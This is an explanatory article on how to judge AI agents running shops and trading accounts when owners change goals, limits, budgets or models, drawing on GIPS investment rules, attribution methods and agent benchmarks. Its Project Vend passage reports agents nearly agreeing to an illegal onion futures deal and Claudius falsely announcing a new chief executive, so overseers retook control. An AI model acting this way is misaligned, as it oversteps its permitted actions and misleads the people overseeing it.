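A time-weighted return removes the effect of an owner's deposits and withdrawals, but not the effects of other changes the owner makes. Halfway through the year, an owner might give the agent a different goal, forbid some of its methods, pay for more computing or staff, or replace the AI model. The account still has a single balance on 31 December, but whether that balance can be used to score one agent at one job depends on what changed.

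Investment firms face similar changes when clients revise their instructions or a fund manager leaves, and the GIPS standards have rules for both. Applying those rules to AI agents is again an inference, and some fit better than others.

### A new goal

A mandate is what the client has asked the firm to do with the money. When a client changes the mandate, the firm moves the account to another composite and leaves its earlier results in the old one (3.A.10). The firm's own tactical decisions are not a valid reason to move an account. In CFA Institute's example, a fund could buy shares anywhere in the world but held none in Japan for five years. The firm may not relabel that record as "global, excluding Japan", because staying out of Japan was its own choice.

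The same distinction applies to agents. If a shop agent switches from snacks to T-shirts because it expects to earn more, the results before and after the switch belong in the same record. If the owner tells it to stop pursuing profit and start selling lunch to staff at cost, the old record should end, because a falling balance is no longer a sign of bad work.

When an agent's goal changes, its comparator has to change too. CFA Institute requires a comparator that reflects the mandate (1.A.18), and a firm that changes it must disclose the date of the change (4.C.32). For example, if an owner tells a trading agent to hold large US shares until the end of June and short-term government debt after that, the comparator should switch from large US shares to short-term government debt on the same date.

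| | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +9.0% | +2.5% | +11.7% |
| Share index all year | +10.0% | +12.0% | +23.2% |
| Share index, then government debt | +10.0% | +2.0% | +12.2% |

The agent trails the share index by 11.5 percentage points, mostly because it followed its instructions, and trails the matching comparator by half a percentage point.

### New limits on what the agent may do

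A firm has discretion over an account if it can carry out its strategy in that account. Each firm writes its own definition of discretion and must keep accounts that don't meet it out of its composites (3.A.2). When a client's new restriction takes away the firm's discretion, CFA Institute requires the firm to remove the account from its composite going forward and forbids removing it retroactively.

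For a shop agent, a cap on order size or a ban on advertising could have the same effect. If the owner refuses an order for $400 of stock before a busy week, the owner is partly responsible for the lost sales. But a limit that the owner sets at the start and never changes is part of the task.

Copying the GIPS rule exactly could hide an agent's worst losses. In one of CFA Institute's examples, a client tells the firm on 25 May to sell everything in an account. A firm that calculates monthly returns includes the account in its composite for April but not for May. Owners of agents are likely to step in when something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent starts May with $1,000 and has $800 on 25 May, when its owner takes over. A record that stops on 30 April omits the 20% loss that made the owner intervene.

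Evaluators should value the account on the day of the intervention and include all performance up to that point. CFA Institute allows this for the last remaining account in a composite, which is the closest match to an agent with only one account.

### More tokens, tools or staff

CFA Institute forbids a firm from starting a new composite when its resources, process or staff change but its strategy does not. The firm must update the composite's description instead (3.A.6). For example, a fund that begins using futures contracts to invest its spare cash may keep its record if it discloses the date of the change. Under this rule, an agent that gets a better web browser would also keep its record.

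That rule suits someone who wants to know how the shop has done over time, but it is poor for comparing agents, because extra resources can change a score greatly even when the model stays the same. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning, which differ in how much text the model writes to itself before acting. The simulated clock kept running while it wrote.

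| Reasoning level | Average over all task types | Tasks that depend on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 42.1% | 0.0% |

More reasoning improved the agent's overall results but delayed it enough that it missed deadlines. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay, the agent solved 34.4% of the timed tasks at the high reasoning level. Raising a trading agent's reasoning level might therefore improve its research but make it place orders later.

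AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so a token budget can be stated in money. For each model, Froger and colleagues plot how many tasks it solved for less than a given cost. All the curves flatten, so beyond some point a larger budget bought few extra solutions.

For a shop, an evaluator would have to run the agent separately at each budget, because an agent with less to spend might plan differently from the start. Suppose two agents each use their whole budget:

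| Yearly budget for model usage | Agent E, profit before usage | Agent E, net profit | Agent F, profit before usage | Agent F, net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | $250 | $150 | $100 |
| $200 | $500 | $300 | $600 | $400 |
| $800 | $700 | −$100 | $1,300 | $500 |

Agent E is the better choice for an owner who can spend $50, and F is better at $200 or more. If the owner raised the budget from $200 to $800 in July, the year's balance would combine results from two rows of this table and wouldn't show how the agent performs at either budget. Other owners can use the full table to look up the budget they can afford.

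### A new model with the old notes

Suppose a shop's owner replaces the agent's model on 1 July but keeps its notes, tools and instructions. The GIPS standards provide a good argument that the shop still has one record. CFA Institute treats performance as the record of the firm, not the individual, and forbids firms from defining composites solely by who manages the money. If a fund's only decision maker leaves and a successor follows the same strategy, the firm must link the old results to the new ones. CFA Institute explains in a published answer that the firm must also disclose a change of staff that would help a client interpret the record.

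An agent's notes strengthen this argument. CFA Institute gives the example of a firm that acquired a fund's record and key decision maker, who left two years later. The firm may keep using the record if the decision-making process is still largely intact and the decision maker stayed long enough to pass on what others needed to know. The notes could pass on the same kind of knowledge, such as which suppliers deliver late.

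But GIPS is stricter when a record moves to a new firm. CFA Institute sets four conditions for linking the old results to the new firm's (1.A.32):

- The new firm must employ substantially all of the investment decision makers.
- The decision-making process must remain substantially intact and independent.
- The new firm must have records that support the performance.
- There must be no break in the track record.

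The shop with a new model meets the tests for records and continuity. It arguably meets the test for process too, if the process consists of the instructions and tools. It fails the test for decision makers, because the old model made all the decisions and has been entirely replaced. When a fund manager leaves, by contrast, analysts and other colleagues usually stay.

Gaia2 shows how much the model can matter when everything around it stays the same. In one part of the test, a main agent plans the work and helper agents operate the apps. Teams using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in both roles solved 8.5% of the tasks, and teams using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles solved 29.3%. Replacing Llama with Claude in only one role roughly doubled the Llama team's score, to 16.2% or 18.3% depending on the role. A record from before such a change would therefore be a poor guide to performance after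 it.

Models also differ from fund managers in that AI companies can copy them. When a manager changes firms, the old firm and the new one may both show the same record if they meet the conditions, so the move adds only one claim to it. But thousands of owners could install the same model with a copy of its notes, and if each could carry the record over, thousands of shops would advertise the results of one.

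The case for a new record is stronger if anyone will use it to choose an agent, since the new model will make the next decisions. The owner can still add up the money made before and after the replacement, with its date marked. That total measures how the shop did, which is what the GIPS rule about firms was meant to address.

### Project Vend

Project Vend, a real shop that Anthropic runs with Andon Labs, has been through all four kinds of change. An agent nicknamed Claudius sells snacks and other goods to Anthropic's employees. The shop began with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a small refrigerator in the San Francisco office. The agent's instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below $0. It lost money in this first phase, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

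Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December of that year, describes what changed in the second phase.

| Kind of change | What Anthropic and Andon Labs changed |
|---|---|
| Goal | A second agent, the "CEO", set targets such as $15,000 of revenue in a quarter |
| Limits | The CEO had to approve financial decisions, and Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them |
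| Resources | A customer database, a web browser, payment links, an agent that designed merchandise, and three more vending machines |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5 |

The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but this is weak evidence that the newer models were better shopkeepers. Anthropic combined the profits of all the locations, so some of the growth may have come from the additional machines. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks on prices and delivery times one of the most effective changes, and an owner could have introduced them without changing the model.

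The figures for the CEO agent are just as hard to interpret. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite the CEO.

People also stepped in throughout. They stocked the shelves, and Claudius had no access to payments, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. One employee stopped the agents from agreeing on a price for a later delivery of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. The project's overseers had to take back control after Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. Anthropic does not count the purchases that people refused or changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much discretion the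 agent had.

Anthropic warns that there is "not a completely clean demarcation between phases", because it kept adjusting the system. The closest thing to a fair comparison came when it let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to trick both the first-phase and second-phase versions, but Anthropic's account gives no profit figures for either.

### Splitting the record

The simplest way to handle a change is to value the account on the day it happens and publish the results before and after it separately, each with its own comparator. CFA Institute gives the example of a fund that had no accounts for twelve days in June 2019 while another firm was taking it over. The report gives returns of 1.22% for January to May and 3.98% for July to December, and marks the gap. The firm may not link the two periods, so at the end of 2020 it can report a one-year return but not a three-year or five-year one.

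Splitting the record at each change works for any account, including a real shop, and takes almost no extra work. But frequent changes leave periods too short to judge. Splitting the record of Project Vend at every new model, tool and location would produce many such periods. An owner can avoid some of this by saving up changes and making them together on a few dates, but will then not know which change mattered.

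The periods can also differ in ways unrelated to the change. A new shop that starts with little money can grow several times over in a few months, while a larger one runs out of shelf space and customers. If the owner replaces the model after the fast early growth, the replacement looks like a failure.

### Running copies with and without the change

In a simulation, the evaluator can save the shop at the moment of the change and run several copies from there, some with the change and some without it. The saved state has to include the cash, stock, orders in transit, emails, customers and the agent's notes.

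Suppose an agent running a simulated shop turns $500 into $3,000 in the first 180 days of a year. The evaluator saves the simulation on day 180 and runs ten copies to day 365, five with the old model and five with a new one.

| | Final account values of the five copies | Average | Growth since day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $5,200, $5,600, $5,700, $6,100, $6,400 | $5,800 | +93% |
| New model | $6,000, $6,300, $6,700, $7,100, $7,400 | $6,700 | +123% |

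A split record would show growth of 500% before the change and 123% after it, which would make the new model look much worse. But based on the copies, the old model would have grown the account by only 93% over the same months. The new model earned about $900 more than that, although its worst copy finished with less money than two copies of the old one.

The $900 applies only to a change on day 180 in this shop. The new model inherited its predecessor's stock and notes, and might have earned more or less if it had run the shop from the beginning. Measuring that would take another set of runs with the new model from day 1.

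Nobody can copy a real shop's customers to test two models on them, but an owner with several machines could change the model in some and leave it alone in the others. If weekly profit rises from $100 to $160 in the machines with the new model and from $90 to $130 in the rest, the new model seems to add about $20 a week. This assumes that profits would otherwise have risen by the same amount everywhere, which is doubtful if the machines are in different offices.

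A trading account is easier to copy. The owner can let the new model trade the real money while the old one makes simulated trades, starting from the same holdings. Both trade in the same market, and a small account's orders will barely affect prices.

### Benchmarks that change things mid-run

Some recent benchmarks change the conditions partway through a task to test whether agents adapt. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price and the aim is to reach the answer as cheaply as possible. It measures how often an agent's sequence of tool calls exactly matches the cheapest one. The versions with and without a change start with the same tool prices, so their scores are comparable.

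CostBench has four kinds of change. The table shows the distance between the cheapest plan with each change and the cheapest plan without it, from 0 for identical plans to 1 for completely different ones.

| Change | Does the agent get notice? | Distance between plans | Effect on exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned tool | Yes | 0.54 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 5 to 10 points |
| New user preferences | Yes | 0.30 | All models lost some |
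| New tool prices | No | 0.38 | GPT-5 lost about 20 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 |
| Removed tools | No | 0.21 | Mixed |

The price changes hurt performance the most, even though banning a tool altered the cheapest plan more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of notice, since an agent has to detect a new price before it can respond. Removing tools sometimes made little difference, probably because it left fewer plans to compare. A change in the score can therefore reflect a change in the task's difficulty as well as the agent's ability to adapt.

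These results come from models released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tasks also have only five to eight steps, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent would notice supplier prices rising over several weeks.

Gaia2 scores adaptation as pass or fail. In one example, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend and has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. A checking program compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list written by people, and the agent fails if a required action is missing. GPT-5 at its high reasoning level solved 40% of the adaptation tasks and 69% of the tasks that only required a long series of actions. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of unexpected changes.

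Running the same task with and without the surprise would give a cleaner measure. *DynaWeave* (2026) describes a way to generate such pairs automatically by adding a plausible event to an existing task, along with a rule for checking the agent's response. It also lists other benchmarks with changes partway through, including ToolMaze, in which tools fail temporarily or permanently, and ClawArena, in which new evidence should make the agent revise its beliefs. Neither CostBench nor Gaia2 replaces the model partway through a run.

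Vending-Bench 2 already includes surprises, such as trusted suppliers going out of business, but its final balance does not show how much each one cost the agent. An evaluator could measure this with saved copies. In the example above, the old model finished with an average of $5,800 when nothing changed. Suppose suppliers raise their prices on day 180, and the evaluator tells the agent in some copies but not in others. If the agent finishes with $5,000 when it gets notice and $4,600 when it doesn't, the higher prices cost a well-informed agent $800, and failing to notice them in time cost another $400.

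## Attribution of results to skill, market and circumstances

An agent can beat its comparator because it chose well, because the market rose, or because its rivals were weak. Attribution splits a result into parts by cause. Fund managers mainly use Brinson attribution, which starts from what the account held, and factor regression, which needs only the account's returns. Both need a comparator, which is easy to find for shares in large companies but much harder for a shop.

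### Brinson attribution

Suppose an agent runs a shop with two product lines, snacks and drinks. The comparator is a simple rule that puts half of the money into each line. These are the results for one month:

| | Comparator's share of money | Comparator's return | Agent's share of money | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 50% | 4% | 20% | 3% |
| Drinks | 50% | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Total | 100% | 7% | 100% | 9.4% |

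The agent earned 2.4 percentage points more than the comparator. Brinson attribution splits this advantage into three effects. Allocation is the effect of how the agent divided its money between the lines. Selection is the effect of doing better or worse within a line, for example by choosing better products or prices. Interaction is the remaining effect, which comes from combining the two.

For each line, w is the agent's share of money and r is its return, while W and b are the comparator's share and return. B is the comparator's total return, here 7%. Bacon (2019), in *Performance Attribution*, gives the formulas:

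allocation = (w − W) × (b − B)

selection = W × (r − b)

interaction = (w − W) × (r − b)

| | Allocation | Selection | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | −0.3 × −3 = 0.9 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 | −0.3 × −1 = 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Drinks | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Most of the advantage came from putting more money into drinks. Selection is zero because the agent did one point worse than the comparator on snacks and one point better on drinks. Interaction is positive because the agent had more money in drinks, where it did better, and less in snacks, where it did worse.

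Another version of the allocation formula leaves out B. The total is still 1.8, but snacks would score −1.2 and drinks +3.0, so the agent would lose points for its good decision to move money out of the weaker line.

All of this assumes that the comparator would still have earned 10% on drinks if it had put more money into them. That is doubtful for a vending machine with a few slots, so the allocation effect may be too high.

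### The dispute over interaction

Interaction multiplies the effects of two decisions, allocation and selection, so it is hard to attribute to either one. Bacon argues that it is not an active part of a manager's decisions and that analysts can include it in selection. CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a draft that is not part of the GIPS standards, calls interaction an "unintended cross-product". It recommends adding the term to selection or showing it separately, and advises against splitting it evenly, because managers commonly decide on allocation first and selection second.

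*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) does split the term evenly, because its method treats the two decisions as equals. The choice changes what the agent gets credit for:

| Treatment of interaction | Allocation | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown separately | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Added to selection | 1.8 | 0.6 | |
| Split evenly | 2.1 | 0.3 | |

The separate figure seems most useful for an agent. If the agent's notes show that it put more money into drinks because it had found a cheaper supplier, the 0.6 points reflect a deliberate decision. Otherwise, the two choices may have matched by chance.

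The draft guide's appendix lists a selection formula that already includes interaction, next to a separate formula for interaction. Using both would count interaction twice and give 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0 points here, more than the agent's actual advantage. The guide's worked example uses the correct version.

### Adding up several months

Monthly effects do not add up to the total effect over the whole period. If the month above happened twice, the agent would gain 19.7% and the comparator 14.5%, a gap of 5.2 points, but the two monthly advantages add up to only 4.8 points. The other 0.4 points come from compounding, because the second month starts with more money than the first.

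Analysts use a linking method to close this gap. One approach lets each month's effects grow with the money. Here it multiplies the first month's effects by 1.094 and the second month's by 1.07, giving 3.9 points for allocation, 0 for selection and 1.3 for interaction, which add up to 5.2. But the split can change if the same months come in a different order. Other methods spread the missing amount across the effects, which avoids a leftover but makes the calculation harder to follow.

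Dividing growth factors instead of subtracting returns avoids the problem. The agent's monthly factor relative to the comparator is 1.094 ÷ 1.07, or 1.0224, and squaring this gives the exact ratio of their growth factors after two months. The dispute over interaction remains. CFA Institute includes interaction in selection when firms use this approach, but Spaulding (2025), in a comment letter on the draft, points out that a firm can still calculate it separately.

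Brinson attribution also needs accurate records of what the agent held. A version that uses only the holdings at the start of each period misses trades made during the period, so it suits an agent that trades monthly better than one that trades hourly.

### Factor regression and alpha

An owner who can see an account's daily value but not its trades can use factor regression. The simplest version has one factor, the market:

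account's return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market's return − cash return) + error

The regression uses one set of returns from each trading day and finds the alpha and beta that best fit the data. Beta measures how strongly the account moves with the market, and alpha is the average return that this movement does not explain.

Suppose cash earns 4% in a year and the market earns 14%. Agent G earns 10% with a beta of 0.5, and agent H earns 16% with a beta of 1.5. Cash and market exposure account for 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9% for G and 4 + 1.5 × 10 = 19% for H. G's alpha is therefore +1% and H's is −3%, although H earned more than G and beat the market. An investor could have had roughly H's exposure by borrowing money to buy an index fund.

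An analyst can add more factors to the regression in the same way. If an agent holds mostly fast-growing companies in a year when those companies do well, a regression on the market alone may attribute the gain to alpha. Adding a growth factor attributes it to the agent's exposure to growth stocks instead. Alpha depends on which factors the analyst includes, so a positive alpha is not proof of skill.

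### Ninety-one runs in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, published in November 2026, uses factor regression to test trading agents built on language models. Six models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks in replays of three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks and could not borrow. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators, its current holdings and recent headlines. The simulation filled its orders the next morning and charged trading costs. Some runs hid company names and dates because a model may remember past prices.

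The regression used four factors:

- **Market:** SPY's return minus the return on short-term government debt.
- **Size:** the return of small companies minus SPY's.
- **Growth:** the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, minus SPY's.
- **Momentum:** the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers.

The table gives each model's average return over the whole period in the runs with hidden names, followed by its alpha per year in brackets.

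| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (+3.5%) | −3.7% (−3.0%) | +0.9% (−8.4%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (−1.6%) | −8.4% (−8.9%) | +13.7% (−9.2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (−1.2%) | −5.3% (−1.0%) | +16.9% (−2.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (+1.8%) | +0.4% (−0.5%) | +25.4% (+3.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (−3.2%) | +1.4% (0.0%) | +7.4% (−2.6%) |
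| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (−8.7%) | −1.6% (+2.7%) | +10.6% (+7.7%) |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, some by more than 18 points, mainly because they held less stock. On an average day that year they had only 44% of their money in shares, and an account that is half in cash loses about half as much as the market.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha (roughly, one more than twice its standard error in absolute value). The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the sum of the absolute values of the return's components.

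The negative average alpha probably reflects bad timing as well as bad stock picking. The regression fits a single beta to each period, but the agents changed their exposure a lot. They held an average of 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A fixed beta cannot account for selling near the bottom, so the regression counts some of that loss as negative alpha.

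### Scoring trades against random stocks

The study also compared 9,101 individual buys and sells with SPY over the five trading days after each trade. A buy came out ahead if the stock did better than SPY, and a sell came out ahead if the stock did worse. On average, the agents' choices did 0.10 percentage points worse than SPY, and half came out ahead.

Comparing the agents with SPY can be unfair, because the 56 stocks are companies that are large today and so did well in the past. The study therefore replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the date and direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would on average land at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th.

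The agents used the headlines they received, but the headlines did not improve their returns. Five of the six models were more likely to buy a stock if its headlines were positive, and the sixth hardly traded. The headlines' sentiment score had almost no relationship with the stock's return over the following week. In a separate test, two models earned about as much with the real headlines as with none or with headlines about a different company.

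### Rules in the prompt

Instructions changed how much stock the agents held much more than which stocks they chose. One rule required GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. In all six pairs of runs, it held less stock with the rule than without it, by 30 percentage points on average. Its portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller on average.

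The effect on returns was much less consistent. In a pilot with three models, four risk rules together raised the return by 7.3 points on average. The study split the gain, measured as a sum of daily returns, much as Brinson attribution would:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Holding less or more stock on average | 4.6 |
| When the agent held stock | 3.7 |
| Which stocks it held | 1.0 |
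| Trades at the open on decision days | −0.3 |
| Total | 9.0 |

In a later test of the same four rules with one model and two runs per period, the return fell by 7.5 points on average, with an interval from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6. The rules helped in 2022 and hurt in 2020, when the agent missed more of the rebound. A builder who tested them only in the falling market of 2022 would have concluded that they made the agent a better trader.

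### What no significant alpha can and cannot show

A single run in the study covers about a year, and its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an alpha would have to reach about 14% a year to be statistically significant. An agent with a true alpha of 5%, which would be excellent for a fund manager, would usually fail this test. The lack of a significant alpha in one short run is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no skill.

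The average over 91 runs is much stronger evidence. Its interval barely reaches above zero, so agents like these probably had no useful alpha as a group in these markets. The random-stock test supports the same conclusion and relies on thousands of decisions instead of a few yearly returns. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the reported advantages of language-model strategies largely disappeared over 20 years and more than 100 stocks.

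But the result does not cover every agent. The models ranged from a very small one to mid-size commercial ones, so the strongest were not tested. Each agent made one model call per decision and had no tools, long-term memory or private data. The study also did not cover small companies, whose prices may react to news more slowly.

Rankings between models are even less certain. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

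### Attribution without a market index

There is no index of vending machines that an evaluator could use as a factor. CFA Institute recommends that firms without a suitable comparator present return contribution instead of attribution. A line's contribution is its share of the money multiplied by its return. In the shop above, snacks contributed 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points and drinks 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 points. The owner can see from these figures where the profit came from, but not whether a simpler manager would have made as much.

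In a simulation, the evaluator can find out how much of a result is due to the agent's skill by putting a simpler manager in charge of the same shop. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) do this in *CEO Arena*, where eight companies compete for the same customers over 500 simulated days. Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same stock. Once a week, its agent sets prices, orders goods, and decides how much to spend on advertising, research and service. The score is the company's final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus the company's starting value.

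In the main set-up, a different language model runs each company. Yan and colleagues then replace one model with Rule CEO, a program that follows a fixed policy, and run the market again. The other seven models keep their companies, and the random seed for economic events stays the same. They repeat this for each of the eight models and for three seeds, which gives 27 runs in total. Two differences matter:

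gain over Rule = model's score − Rule CEO's score in the same company

effect on rivals = total score of the other seven with the model − their total with Rule CEO

The comparison is controlled because both managers face the same starting conditions, customers and rival models. A difficult market affects both, so its effect largely cancels out of the gain. This matters because 145 of the 216 company results were losses. The table gives the averages in thousands of dollars. The average score also includes the markets in which Rule CEO replaced one of the model's rivals.

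| Model | Average score | Gain over Rule | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 116 | 350 | 467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 23 | 134 | 157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | 109 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
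| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Astra has the highest average score, but Sol gained more over Rule CEO. Sol's rivals did worse than they would have against Rule CEO, while Astra's rivals did better. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol spent more on marketing and capacity and won more orders from consumers, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue.

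Based on these figures, an investor who cared only about their own company would probably choose Sol, but one who owned all eight companies would much prefer Astra.

### When rivals react

Rivals respond to whoever runs a company, so replacing its manager also changes the rivals' decisions. Suppose an agent buys soda for $1 a can and cuts the selling price from $2.50 to $2.00. If the shop next door keeps its price, the agent sells 100 cans instead of 50 and makes $100 instead of $75. If the other shop cuts its price too, the agent still sells 50 cans and makes $50. A rule that never changed the price would make $75 either way. The same price cut therefore looks $25 better or $25 worse than the rule, depending on how the other shop responds.

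Yan and colleagues saw signs that models react to their rivals. Doubao followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes undercut them, and Sonnet spent more on development when Sol was in the market. The gain over Rule CEO measures the total effect of putting a model in charge, including how these rivals respond. An owner facing the same rivals would want this number, but the gain may differ against others.

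The results also depend on the choice of replacement manager. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison for one seed, using a replacement that never changed anything. DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash had all done worse than Rule CEO for that seed, but all three did better than the inactive manager. Astra's measured effect on its rivals changed from a gain of $170,000 to a loss of $152,000. An inactive company leaves more customers for everyone else, so almost any active manager looks harmful to its rivals by comparison.

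The models' answers can vary between runs even when the seed is fixed. In three runs of the market with the same seed, Sol's average score was $87,000, $17,000 and $67,000. Yan and colleagues also measured the effect of each model on each rival, for a total of 56 pairs. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation across five comparisons in only four pairs. The broad results, such as Doubao's large losses, seem reliable, but most claims that one model hurts another are not.

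The simulator also leaves out loans, staff and regulation. Yan and colleagues tuned Rule CEO in markets with nine companies but tested it in markets with eight, so it may not be the best fixed policy for the test markets.

### The model and its software

A good result can come from an agent's model or from its software. Yan and colleagues gave every model the same tools, instructions and note-keeping system. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a model that did badly might do better with different software.

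*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested both parts by running four trading programs with five models each. All the agents made daily decisions on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The table gives their returns on Tesla shares.

| Program | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
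| InvestorAgent | +33.0% | +40.8% | +10.6% | +11.6% | +28.9% | +25.0% |
| TradeAgent | −4.3% | −38.7% | +21.9% | −6.6% | −5.4% | −6.6% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% |
| DeepFundAgent | +13.9% | −5.5% | −8.0% | −15.4% | −7.0% | −4.4% |
| Average | +3.4% | −8.1% | −1.2% | −9.9% | −3.2% | |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the software matters more than the model. The averages support this, differing by up to 54 points between programs and up to 13 between models. The individual results are less clear, since changing the model inside TradeAgent moved its return by as much as 61 points, and GPT-4.1 had both the best and the worst result in the table. Because the software and the model interact, dividing the credit between them requires a choice like the one about how to treat the interaction term in Brinson attribution.

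HedgeFundAgent's returns were identical to two decimal places under all five models on each of the four assets. Qian and colleagues attribute this to its design, in which many sub-agents send signals to two managers. A simpler possibility is that the models' answers never changed a trade, or that the records contain a mistake. Either way, its returns are weak evidence of how well the models trade.

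The differences between the programs may not reflect skill. Tesla rose 46.9% over the two months, more than any agent earned on it. A program that tended to hold the stock would have scored better than one that tended to bet against it, whatever the quality of their reasoning. Qian and colleagues report one result for each pairing in one short period, so exposure and luck could explain much of the gap.

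Ren and colleagues recommend crediting performance to an agent's design and signals as well as to its model. An owner who already has the agent program can choose a model by comparing candidates in that program alone, over several periods. A company that claims its model trades better than others needs results from several programs, after removing the effect of market exposure.

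## Luck, risk and the length of the test

The same agent can make money in one run and lose it in the next. Some of the difference comes from the agent, because language models choose their words partly at random, and some from market conditions, such as a month of rising prices. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. A longer record or more runs can reduce the effect of luck, but usually more slowly than people expect.

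### How many years it takes to show skill

An agent's yearly Sharpe ratio is S = m ÷ s, where m is its average yearly return above the risk-free rate and s is the volatility of that return. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary.

Over T years, luck makes the measured average differ from the true one by about s ÷ √T, which statisticians call the standard error. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

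t = m ÷ (s ÷ √T) = S × √T

An agent with no skill gets a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time, so analysts often treat 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. Even a Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be excellent for a fund, gives a t-statistic of only about 1 after 60 trading days, because 60 trading days are 0.24 of a year and 2 × √0.24 is about 1.

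Recording the account value more often does not help. Daily returns give 252 times as many data points as yearly ones, but the daily Sharpe ratio is √252 times smaller, and the two effects cancel. The same formula applies to an agent's lead over an index, if S is the average lead divided by the volatility of the lead.

The rule assumes that each day's return is independent of the others and that the agent's average return and volatility stay the same. Neither assumption is safe if the owner changes the agent's model or instructions. The rule also assumes that the evaluator chose the agent and the dates before seeing the results.

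### The minimum track record length

The rule of thumb also ignores the shape of the returns. Some strategies earn a little on most days and occasionally lose a lot, so a short record can make them look safer than they are. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, correct for this with the minimum track record length, the number of returns needed to show that an agent's true Sharpe ratio is above some threshold:

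minimum length = 1 + (1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × S²) × (z ÷ (S − S*))²

Here S is the Sharpe ratio per return (daily if the returns are daily), and S* is the threshold. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Skewness is negative when the large moves are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution, or bell curve.

The table compares normal returns with returns that have occasional crashes (a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20).

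| Measured yearly Sharpe ratio | Threshold | Normal returns | Returns with crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 173 days | 228 days |
| 2 | 1 | 689 days | 906 days |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2,730 days | 2,913 days |

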